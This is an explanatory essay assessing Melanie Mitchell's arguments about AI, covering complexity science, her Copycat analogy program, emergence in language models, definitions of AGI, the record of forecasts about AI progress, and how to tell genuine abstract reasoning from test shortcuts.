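# Melanie Mitchell's skepticism about AI capabilities, AGI and existential risk

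## The complexity science behind Mitchell's view of AI

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico for the study of complex systems. She works on abstraction and analogy in people and machines, and is a prominent sceptic about how far artificial intelligence (AI) has come. According to her *Curriculum Vita*, she earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. She directed the Santa Fe Institute's Adaptive Computation Program from 1992 to 1999 and has been a professor at the institute since 2020.

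Mitchell thinks the AI field misunderstands intelligence and tests it badly. Her recent arguments mostly concern large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text and usually get further training to converse, write code or reason. Developers score LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Many people see rising scores as progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Mitchell distrusts that interpretation. AGI means AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities, though definitions vary and are part of the dispute. She also doubts that AI threatens human survival, partly because she thinks complex societies are resilient. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said that she finds AI fascinating as a way to understand intelligence, but that LLMs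 do not yet have the capacity for analogy, or the internal models of the world, that people use to cope with novelty.

### What a complex system is

In *Complexity: A Guided Tour*, a book for general readers, Mitchell (2009) defines a complex system as a large network of components that follow simple rules without central control. Together the components produce complex collective behaviour, process information, and adapt through learning or evolution. She calls the large-scale behaviour emergent because it arises from the simple rules in ways that are hard to predict. In the wider literature, emergence means the appearance of new large-scale properties that one can describe without tracking each part.

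Mitchell's opening example is army ants. A hundred of them on a flat surface will walk in circles until they die of exhaustion, but half a million, with no leader, will sweep the forest floor in a fan-shaped swarm and link their bodies into a shelter at night.

How such a system uses information is harder to explain. Foraging ants set out at random, and an ant that finds food lays a chemical trail on its way home. Other ants tend to follow strong trails and reinforce them if the food is still there; otherwise the trail evaporates. The pattern of trails therefore shows where food is currently available, although no single ant has all this information. Colonies divide their labour in a similar way. In *Complex systems*, Mitchell (2006) describes an experiment in which the ecologist Deborah Gordon put toothpicks around harvester ant nests. More ants took up nest maintenance, and they did so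 more reliably in older colonies, although the ants were no older. Gordon attributed this to the larger size of older colonies, where an ant that chooses its job partly by how often it meets ants doing other jobs gets a better statistical sample.

The immune system has to deal with invaders it has never met. The body makes about ten million new lymphocytes (white blood cells) a day, each with receptors of a partly random shape. If a cell's receptors bind strongly to an invader and other cells send a confirming signal, the cell multiplies and its daughters mutate. The daughters that bind best multiply in turn, while the body keeps making new random cells in case other invaders appear. Mitchell sees the brain as the same kind of system, with neurons in the place of ants. But she says scientists do not understand how the actions of neurons produce thought, so for the brain the comparison is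 more a research programme than a result.

Mitchell drew four principles from such cases. Information lies in statistical patterns over the whole system. Chance is essential, because a few components must explore a huge space of possibilities. Many small searches run in parallel, and the promising ones get more resources. Exploration starts random and becomes more focused as information comes in. She believed that future AI with sophisticated cognitive abilities would need something similar. An LLM does store what it has learned across billions of numerical weights, but it is much less clear whether anything inside it resembles the colony's gradually narrowing search.

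### The limits of prediction

*Complexity* also has a chapter on chaos, and its main example needs only one line of algebra. Let x be an animal population as a fraction of the most its habitat can carry, and let R combine the birth and death rates. The next generation is then

x(next) = R · x · (1 − x).

With R = 2, any starting population strictly between 0 and 1 settles at 0.5. With R = 3.1, it eventually alternates between about 0.56 and 0.76. As R rises further, the cycle doubles to four values, then eight, then sixteen, until the doublings end and chaos begins just below R = 3.57. Mitchell runs the equation at R = 4 from two starting points, 0.2 and 0.2000000001. The two runs stay close for about thirty steps and then become unrelated, because at R = 4 a small gap doubles at each step on average, and thirty doublings multiply it about a billionfold.

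So a system can follow a known, exact rule and still be impossible to forecast far ahead. Mitchell gives equal weight to the fact that some large-scale regularities stay predictable even when the details do not. For example, the intervals between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669, and the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found the same number for a whole class of equations.

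This is a reason to distrust confident, detailed forecasts about complex systems, whether reassuring or alarming. It does not show that AI progress is chaotic in the technical sense.

### Cellular automata that settle a majority

In the 1990s Mitchell and her colleagues looked for collective computation in cellular automata, which are far simpler than an ant colony. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update together by one fixed rule. Mitchell's group joined the row into a circle and let each cell respond to its own state and to the three cells on either side, so a rule must give an output for each of 2⁷ = 128 neighbourhoods. The task was to determine which value was in the majority at the start. If the row starts with more 1s than 0s, every cell should end at 1, and if it starts with more 0s, every cell should end at 0. This is trivial for a machine that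 can count the whole row, but each cell has access to only seven cells, including itself.

The obvious rule is for each cell to adopt the majority state in its neighbourhood. This fails because the row soon freezes into blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s, and cells in one block get no information about the length of another.

The group therefore used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. Each rule is a string of 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, far too many to test them all. The algorithm began with random strings, scored each by the fraction of test rows it got right, and bred new strings from the better ones over many generations. Some of the resulting rules gave the right answer for most starting rows.

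Nobody could tell from the bits how they did it. Mitchell recalls a lot of staring at diagrams before the mechanism became clear. Stretches that start with mostly 1s quickly fill with 1s, and likewise for 0s. Where a block of 1s has a block of 0s on its right, the border stays fixed. Where a block of 0s has a block of 1s on its right, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s opens between them and spreads both ways at the same speed. One edge of the checkerboard crosses the block of 0s while the other crosses the block of 1s, each moving toward a fixed border on the far side. The edge crossing the smaller block arrives first, so the smaller block vanishes and the larger one grows. In this way the row compares the lengths of the two blocks, which no single cell could measure.

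The physicist James Crutchfield, who joined the project, treated these borders as particles that carry information and process it when they collide. Using the particles and their collisions, the group could predict a rule's score without running it and explain its errors. Mitchell adds that the scientists imposed this description, and that nothing in the automaton refers to the particles.

The automaton does one narrow job and nobody would call it intelligent, but it shows that parts with almost no information can jointly answer a question about the whole. That makes it less strange that a brain can do so. The work also bears on testing. Mitchell's group could tell from the score that a rule worked, but to find out how, they also had to describe its behavior in terms of particles. She and her co-authors later asked people who claim emergence in LLMs for the same kind of description.

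### Copycat and the letter strings

Analogy came into Mitchell's work earlier, with Copycat, the program she spent six years building with Hofstadter. It worked on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Almost everyone answers ijl, replacing the last letter with its successor in the alphabet. But ijd also follows a rule (replace the last letter with d), and so does leaving ijk alone (replace every c with d). Mitchell concedes that she may not be able to convince someone who prefers ijd. She defends ijl half-jokingly by saying that such people would have been eaten by tigers in the Pleistocene. Her serious point is that people evolved to make analogies at a level of abstraction that helped them survive.

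The right level depends on context. For iijjkk, most people answer iijjll, replacing the concept "letter" with "group of letters". For kji, most answer lji, replacing "rightmost" with "leftmost" because the alphabetical sequence now runs from right to left. Mitchell calls this kind of substitution conceptual slippage and regards it as the essence of analogy.

The hardest of these cases is xyz. The letter z has no successor, and Copycat's alphabet does not wrap around to a, which rules out the popular answer xya. People then offer xyd, xyy or just xy. A few notice that abc and xyz are mirror images at opposite ends of the alphabet. If first corresponds to last, then rightmost should become leftmost and successor should become predecessor. The rule is then "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

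Copycat works on such problems through hundreds of small pieces of code, called codelets, with no master procedure directing them. Each codelet proposes or tests one bit of structure, such as a link between two letters or a match between two strings. The program also has a network of concepts in which activity spreads from each concept to its neighbours. When the concept *opposite* is active, the program more readily substitutes *leftmost* for *rightmost*. A number called the temperature is higher when the program has built less structure, and a higher temperature makes the codelets' choices more random.

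Mitchell follows one run of the program on the string mrrjjj, again with abc changing to abd. The temperature starts at 100 and falls to 76 after 96 codelets have run. It reaches 53, then rises to 58 when a weaker rule replaces a better one by chance. By the time it falls to 36, the program has grouped the letters as m, rr and jjj. If it stopped there, it would give its most frequent answer, mrrkkk. But it has also begun to link the lengths of the groups, 1, 2 and 3, which are a hidden counterpart to a, b, c. This can lead to a subtler answer, mrrjjjj, in which the last group grows from three letters to four. The program's resemblance to foraging ants is deliberate.

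Copycat has clear limits as evidence about intelligence. Its makers supplied the concepts by hand, the program starts every problem in the same state, and its world contains only letters. It shows that distributed, context-sensitive search can produce humanlike analogies, but not that such search is the only way to produce them. LLMs, which learn their concepts from text, are the obvious alternative, though how well they do on analogy tests is a separate question. Some of Mitchell's examples from 2009 are also out of date. She listed describing a photograph among the things computers could not do, and they now do it routinely.

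### Emergence in large language models

Around 2022 AI researchers began to use "emergence" in a different sense. Jason Wei and colleagues applied it to abilities that small language models lack but large ones have, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Three-digit addition became a standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

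Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, which the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published in 2026, object that a jump of this kind is not what complexity science means by the term. Their minimum requirement is a new, compressed description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics is the model case: an engineer can predict a flow from a few bulk quantities and ignore the individual molecules. This is how they read "more is different", the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase for the way large collections of parts come to obey new rules. No sudden change is needed. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

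- growth in the number of parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description;
- the system passes through something like a phase transition, again into an organisation with a new description;
- the system makes use of compressed internal representations;
- it develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- abilities from one task carry over to different tasks.

They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form a quartz crystal with electrical properties nobody designed. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain or an LLM draws its structure from a complex environment. For an LLM, that environment is an enormous body of human text, so an impressive ability may simply come from its training. Emergence is still possible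 in such a system, but its behaviour alone is not enough to show it.

A jump in a test score fails on several counts. It may not be a jump at all, since Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that some of the sudden rises become gradual under a more continuous measure. This could happen with the addition figures if a sum counts as right only when all three digits are right, and errors in the digits are independent. Accuracy per digit of 22%, 43% and 93% would then give roughly the reported 1%, 8% and 80%. Schaeffer found this somewhat reassuring, and told Miller in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that if AGI does emerge, "we should be able to see it coming". The dispute is unresolved, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge studies that question how far the smoothing generalises.

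Their own objection would stand even if every jump were real. Temperature, which drives the freezing of water, is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of an LLM combines huge amounts of interdependent text and weights. A computer program may also work only once its last component is in place, so its performance jumps from zero to perfect without anything having emerged. Evidence of emergence would have to show reorganisation inside the network. One candidate they discuss is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which was found to contain an internal representation of the board. They stop short of calling this emergence, because another study found something closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

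An LLM that does pass would have an emergent capability, but the three authors set a higher standard for emergent *intelligence*. They define intelligence as solving a broad range of problems quickly and with few resources, using a few concepts that are easy to adapt, or "less is more". The inverse-square law is such a concept, since physicists applied it by analogy across gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. A pocket calculator contains many efficient procedures but cannot connect any of them. They suspect that LLMs are more like a vast collection of calculators than like a mathematician. A higher score does not establish intelligence in this sense either, because it does not show how many separate tricks produced it.

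They offer one experimental contrast. Monkeys and people can both learn a hidden rule linking arbitrary symbols by long trial and error, and a characteristic pattern of activity then appears in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. A person who is told the rule in words forms the pattern within minutes. Nobody, they say, has yet demonstrated this sort of change in an LLM. Their point seems weaker than they suggest, since LLMs do adjust their behaviour to instructions in a prompt without retraining. Researchers could test whether a comparable internal reorganisation accompanies that adjustment.

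A natural reply is that a useful capability matters even if the system achieves it without economy of means. A system that could do every job a person can do would transform the economy, and could do great harm, even if it relied on a billion unconnected tricks. Krakauer and colleagues accept much of this. They expect many LLM capabilities to exceed human ones, as calculators have in arithmetic for over a century, and say brute force may prove extraordinarily useful on problems that need it. Because their definition of intelligence includes economy of means, part of their conclusion is true by definition and does not predict what LLMs will be able to do.

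The rest of the argument is an empirical prediction that a model using compact concepts should handle situations unlike its training data, while one relying on a large collection of tricks should fail there. If LLMs keep succeeding on problems that are really new, the distinction loses most of its practical importance.

### Which claims rest on which science

Complexity science does not by itself support scepticism about AI. An LLM is a large network of simple units whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts, which comes close to Mitchell's definition of a complex system. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats deep learning as inherently involving emergence in the complex-systems sense. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, argues that dismissing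 LLMs as "just next-token prediction" misunderstands how complex systems work. Mitchell wrote in 2009 that no single science of complexity yet existed, so the field has no established laws from which to deduce AI's prospects.

Some of her later claims do come from this background, including her demand that anyone who claims emergence look inside the network and her argument from the resilience of societies. Her remark to Riley that human generality owes more to our social embedding than to individual intelligence is more loosely connected, through its similarity to the ant colony.

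Mitchell's case against LLM intelligence depends mainly on claims from cognitive science that analogy is central to thought, that understanding requires models of the world, and that a system can give a right answer without having the relevant concept. These claims come from Hofstadter's work and Copycat, and their support has to come from experiments on people and machines. Someone could accept everything in *Complexity* and still expect AGI soon if they think LLMs already form such concepts or can do without them.

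## How close general intelligence is

Mitchell rarely says when she expects general intelligence. Most of her argument concerns what machines lack, and readers have to infer what it implies about timing.

### The barrier of meaning

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, a 2019 book for general readers, Mitchell borrowed the phrase "the barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered whether AI would ever crash it. People understand the situations they meet, but in her view the programs of 2019 labelled images and translated sentences without understanding either. She attributed human understanding to an intuitive knowledge of objects, living things and other people, much of which infants have very early. People build on this knowledge to form mental models, which let them simulate what will happen next or what might have happened instead.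 They apply these models to new cases through abstraction and analogy.

The book gives the example of a short story in which a man orders a rare hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The text doesn't say whether he ate it, but any reader knows he didn't. Language programs of the time were unreliable on such questions, but current chatbots routinely answer them correctly. Either LLMs have got some way past the barrier or the story was a poor test of it.

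*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) records Mitchell's tentative account of intelligence. It involves a model of oneself and one's surroundings that generates expectations, a close link to the ability to affect the world, and the ability to apply the lessons of one case to relevantly similar ones. Language models trained only on text can arguably form expectations and apply lessons in this way, but they had almost no ability to affect the world until companies gave them tools.

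### Four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) blames four mistaken assumptions for AI's repeated swings between "springs" of optimism and investment and "winters" of disappointment. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

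Mitchell disputes the assumption that progress on narrow tasks leads by degrees to general intelligence. Admirers described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as first steps towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She argues that common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle.

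Of these examples, GPT-3 has held up poorly. ChatGPT and its successors, which came from the same line of work, can converse, program and do mathematics. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the example at the time. Its author put GPT-3 at about 1% of general intelligence and chess at 0.001%, admittedly crude guesses, and added that even DeepMind's methods for Go had carried over quickly to other games. The reviewer agreed that people overrate first steps. Mitchell was right that one striking success doesn't show general intelligence is close, but GPT-3 was a real step towards it.

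Mitchell also disputes the assumption that what people find easy must be easy for machines. She argues that the reverse is closer to the truth, an observation known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Perception and movement evolved over a very long time, so people do these things without noticing how complex they are, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin addition. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", they meant challenging for people. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested charades as a harder game for a machine, since it requires acting, language and a sense of what other players are thinking. The LessWrong reviewer accepts all this but thinks AI researchers learned it long ago.

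Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for naming programs after the mental abilities one hopes they have. In 1976 McDermott suggested renaming a routine called UNDERSTAND to G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still tell that it understood something. An IBM executive later announced that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Researchers also give tests wishful names. Beating people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation doesn't show that a program has general language understanding. Mitchell's warning is good advice for interpreting claims about AI, but it doesn't establish how capable any particular system is.

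Finally, Mitchell challenges the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a computer could have it given enough processing power and the right software. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once observed that the largest networks had billions of connections while the brain has trillions, and was sure "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell counters the assumption with research on embodied cognition, according to which people's concepts depend on perception, action and emotion. She doubts that intelligence can be separated from emotions, social biases and a sense of self.

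The reviewer considers this the weakest part of the paper. Even if the body did some of the computing, the reviewer argues, engineers would need perhaps 2, 10 or 100 times more processing power, which makes little difference in the long run. The reviewer adds that even if emotion shapes human reasoning, it need not shape a machine's. The point about emotion is good, but the one about processing power doesn't address Mitchell's argument, which is about where concepts come from, not how much computing they take. A commenter under the review made a better case for bodies, arguing that a robot that can push a block, and compare the result with not pushing it, gets much cleaner evidence about causes than a program that watches thousands of hours of video. That makes a body useful but not indispensable, and a good simulation might serve instead. Mitchell now holds roughly this view. She told Riley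 that she is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though having one makes learning more efficient.

### What "general" is supposed to mean

In a column for the journal *Science*, Mitchell (2024) described how the meaning of AGI has changed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as promising that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. Laundry and plumbing then proved much harder for machines than chess, and definitions of AGI narrowed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines it in terms of "pretty much any cognitive task", and OpenAI in terms of "most economically valuable work", where "most" allows manual jobs to be left out.

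Her deeper objection is that many AI researchers treat intelligence as a quantity that can increase indefinitely. She says most cognitive scientists see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that suits a particular way of life and depends heavily on culture and other people. She therefore doubts that an AI at human level would quickly improve itself far beyond that level. People, she argues, can't easily re-engineer their own brains, and have become collectively smarter through schools, libraries and computers. This comparison is not very convincing, because an AI system does not need insight into its own workings to speed up AI research. It can write the code and run the experiments that go into training its successor, as human engineers do.

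In spring 2026 Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer gathered specialists in neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and AI to examine AI companies' definitions of AGI. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell said the companies see intelligence as a set of small tasks, while cognitive science sees it much more broadly. The broader view includes learning quickly from others, working out how tasks fit together and intervening in the physical world. Krakauer added that art and science are especially hard to reduce to solving tasks. The participants gave expert opinions about the concept and did not measure any AI system. They disagreed on some points and plan to write a position paper.

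Other academics have considered the same confusion and reached different conclusions. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, argued in *Nature* that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", provided one compares them fairly with people (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that not even people are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess by the standard of computers. They would replace AGI with a goal based on how fast a system learns new tasks.

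Mitchell told Riley that she agrees with Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, that people are in many cases not very general. This concession weakens her case for skepticism, because if people are specialists too, an AI may not need humanlike generality to take over much of what they do.

### Jobs are not bundles of tasks

Mitchell replies to that worry in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review from June 2026. A person who is good at advanced mathematics can also do simple sums, but an AI model may excel at one problem and fail unexpectedly at a similar one, which is what people mean by "jagged intelligence". Researchers at Apple produced such failures by adding irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. He has 190 kiwis whatever their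 size, yet every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with this kind of distraction. That result is from 2025 and doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 make the same mistake.

Mitchell argues that forecasts of mass automation rely on tests of separate tasks, such as classifying a scan or writing code to a specification. A worker also has to see how tasks affect each other and adapt when circumstances change. For Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), she gave the example of loading a dishwasher, which robots can already do. If a dog licks the dishes, the robot should realise that they need another rinse, even though nobody thought to include that in the task. She also quotes the information scholars Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who say that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

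This explains how AI systems can score highly while few jobs are lost. Automation could still go further, because a system might also learn how tasks fit together, and companies now build agents that carry out long, multi-step projects. How much further depends largely on how quickly those agents improve.

### The record of forecasts

People who expect AGI soon can reply that the same methods keep working. Developers made networks larger and trained them on more text, then rewarded correct answers, let the models reason at length before replying, and gave them tools. This produced one kind of system that converses, translates, programs and proves theorems, without anyone first having to solve common sense as a separate problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that to predict well what people will write, a network has to learn about the world they are writing about. But Mitchell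 also quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd was more bullish than most, and predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. It had reached 94% by September. The forecasters who were too optimistic were mostly heads of AI companies, and they were not far off, since what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

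Forecast errors look less one-sided in other periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI scientists six years after they took it and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. None of these records shows experts recently overestimating AI progress.

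Mitchell could object that most such forecasts concern benchmarks, which she distrusts, but that objection doesn't apply to revenue, since customers presumably pay for something they can use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they were at $100 billion by July. However, Todd's finding that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment fits Mitchell's skepticism.

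In the 2021 paper, Mitchell explained why experts are too optimistic about AI, and she expected its cycle of springs and winters to continue. This part of the paper has clearly held up badly, because experts have since more often been too pessimistic about what AI could do, and no winter has come. One of her examples of optimism was a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether Legg was wrong now depends on whose definition of human-level AI one uses.

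### Her examples in late 2026

Mitchell opened that paper with driverless cars. Elon Musk had promised in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year, and several carmakers had set 2020 as their target. Those predictions were wrong, but Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several US cities. Its cars have also failed to stop for school buses, which led to a recall in December 2025.

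Mitchell would expect failures like this, in situations that most drivers understand at a glance. She describes a similar case in which Tesla's software kept braking at a billboard that showed a police officer with a stop sign. The missed dates also support her view. But Waymo's cars do a useful job without much common sense, which counts against any suggestion that self-driving cars required humanlike understanding.

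Radiology is a better example for her argument. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Mitchell wrote in The Yale Review that ten years later AI had replaced no radiologists and there was a dire shortage of them. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton has admitted he was wrong about jobs. The shortage refutes his advice about training, but it does not show whether software reads scans better than radiologists do. Reading scans is only one task, and Mitchell herself argues that being able to do a task is different from being able to do a whole job.

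In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models might be six to twelve months from doing everything software engineers do, end to end. That deadline has not quite passed. The research group METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete at a given reliability, based on how long they would take a person. According to Todd, most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, still scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. So AI does a large and growing share of the work, and Mitchell is right that it does not yet do the whole job. However, a skeptic who accepts only complete replacement as a refutation will still be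 right even when AI does almost all of the work.

Mathematics is the hardest case to judge. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a great open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra had formalised and verified the proof. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

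Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* episode starts from the observation that AI is advancing much faster in mathematics than in other fields, and unevenly even there. This appears to fit Moravec's paradox. In 2021 Mitchell had already listed "solving complex mathematical problems" among things that are very hard for people and relatively easy for machines. Mathematics also favours AI because a computer can check a proof, which gives training a clear signal that few other kinds of work provide.

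This defence is only partly convincing. Unlike chess and Go, which are finite games, research mathematics is open-ended. Solving a problem that has defeated people for decades is likely to require forming new concepts or finding unexpected analogies, which Mitchell says LLMs are weak at. The proofs also weaken the suspicion, raised in her co-authored paper on emergence, that an LLM is more like a vast collection of calculators than like a mathematician. And if every success is explained as a task that was always easy for machines, the paradox can never be wrong. A fairer test is the list of hard things she gave in 2021: making sense of what one sees, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone. Machines now converse fluently and routinely describe photographs. They are less capable in the physical world, though Waymo's cars are a partial exception.

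Mitchell's claims about what kind of intelligence AI has are better supported than her hints about when general intelligence will arrive. She still describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Driverless taxis and mathematical proofs do little to refute that. But an alien intelligence could still do most human work, and could do so soon, so being right about the kind of intelligence tells us less about the timing than her earlier writing suggests.

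### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". Neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society points out, and there is no generally accepted test. Further scores for GPT-6 Astra won't help resolve this disagreement until people say what would count as AGI.

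Mitchell finds none of the proposed tests satisfactory. She told Scienceline that one popular test, whether a machine can work out how to make a million dollars on the internet, seemed a misguided definition of human-level intelligence. In her *Science* column, she leaves the question to long-term research on the general principles of intelligence. That research may answer it, but until then her approach offers no way to show that either side is wrong.

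Other proposed tests are more usable. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test, in which a system must do work that employers pay people to do. A strict version would address the jobs argument directly by requiring the system to take over a whole job for months, decide for itself what needs doing, and handle surprises such as the dog at the dishwasher without human help.

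The speed of learning, the measure Goldfeder and colleagues favour, is more relevant to Mitchell's claims that AI differs in kind from human intelligence. One could give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar work and count the examples and hours each needs to learn it. If the model kept up with the employee across many kinds of work, it would be hard to say what the barrier of meaning still prevented it from doing. If models could do the jobs but needed thousands of times as many examples to learn them, Mitchell would be right that they learn differently from people, but they would still be AGI in OpenAI's economic sense.

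## Whether AI models reason with abstract concepts

The best-known test of abstract reasoning in machines is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Mitchell thinks ARC is a good domain for studying abstraction, but she doubts that a correct grid shows the solver has grasped the concept behind the puzzle.

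### Right answers from the wrong rule

Suppose a puzzle has grids of a single row, and the two examples are:

- green, grey, cyan → grey
- red, red, orange, red, red → orange

The new row is blue, yellow, magenta. Most people would decide that the rule is "take the middle colour" and answer yellow.

AI models usually get these puzzles as text, with an arbitrary number for each colour. A model would receive 3 5 8 → 5 and 2 2 7 2 2 → 7, and then the new row 1 4 6. Instead of taking the middle number, it could find the numbers that occur least often and, if there are several, take the second smallest of them. In the first example every number occurs once, and the second smallest is 5. In the second, only 7 occurs once. For the new row this rule gives 4 (yellow), which is correct. But if the new row were cyan, blue, yellow (8 1 4), the rule would again give yellow, although blue is in the middle.

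The rows above are an illustration, but the rule comes from an experiment by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), described in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced that rule for a very similar puzzle and got the right answer. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a surface pattern that gives right answers on a test without the concept the test was meant to measure.

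### Clever Hans and the six principles

Psychologists met the same problem long before computers existed. In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic and reading clocks, tapping out the answers with a hoof. An official inquiry judged these abilities genuine because the horse could perform even when its trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

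Mitchell retells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Mitchell also published the argument in *AI Magazine* in 2026. She thinks AI researchers should borrow the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, and proposes six principles:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey's grin looks happy to us but signals terror.
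2. Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and generalises.
4. Be curious about the mechanism that produces the answers.
5. Distinguish performance (what a subject does on a test) from competence (the underlying ability).
6. Analyse the errors, and value negative results.

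Her example for the second principle is a 2007 study in which infants watched a circle try to climb a hill. A triangle helped it up and a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, which looked like a preference for helpful behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced at the top after being helped, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The first study's lead author answered with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell says that such exchanges are common in psychology and rare in AI.

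The fifth principle can count in a subject's favour. Because babies under about nine months do not search for hidden objects, Jean Piaget concluded that they do not know the objects still exist. Later psychologists argued that these babies do know this but cannot remember or coordinate the steps of a search.

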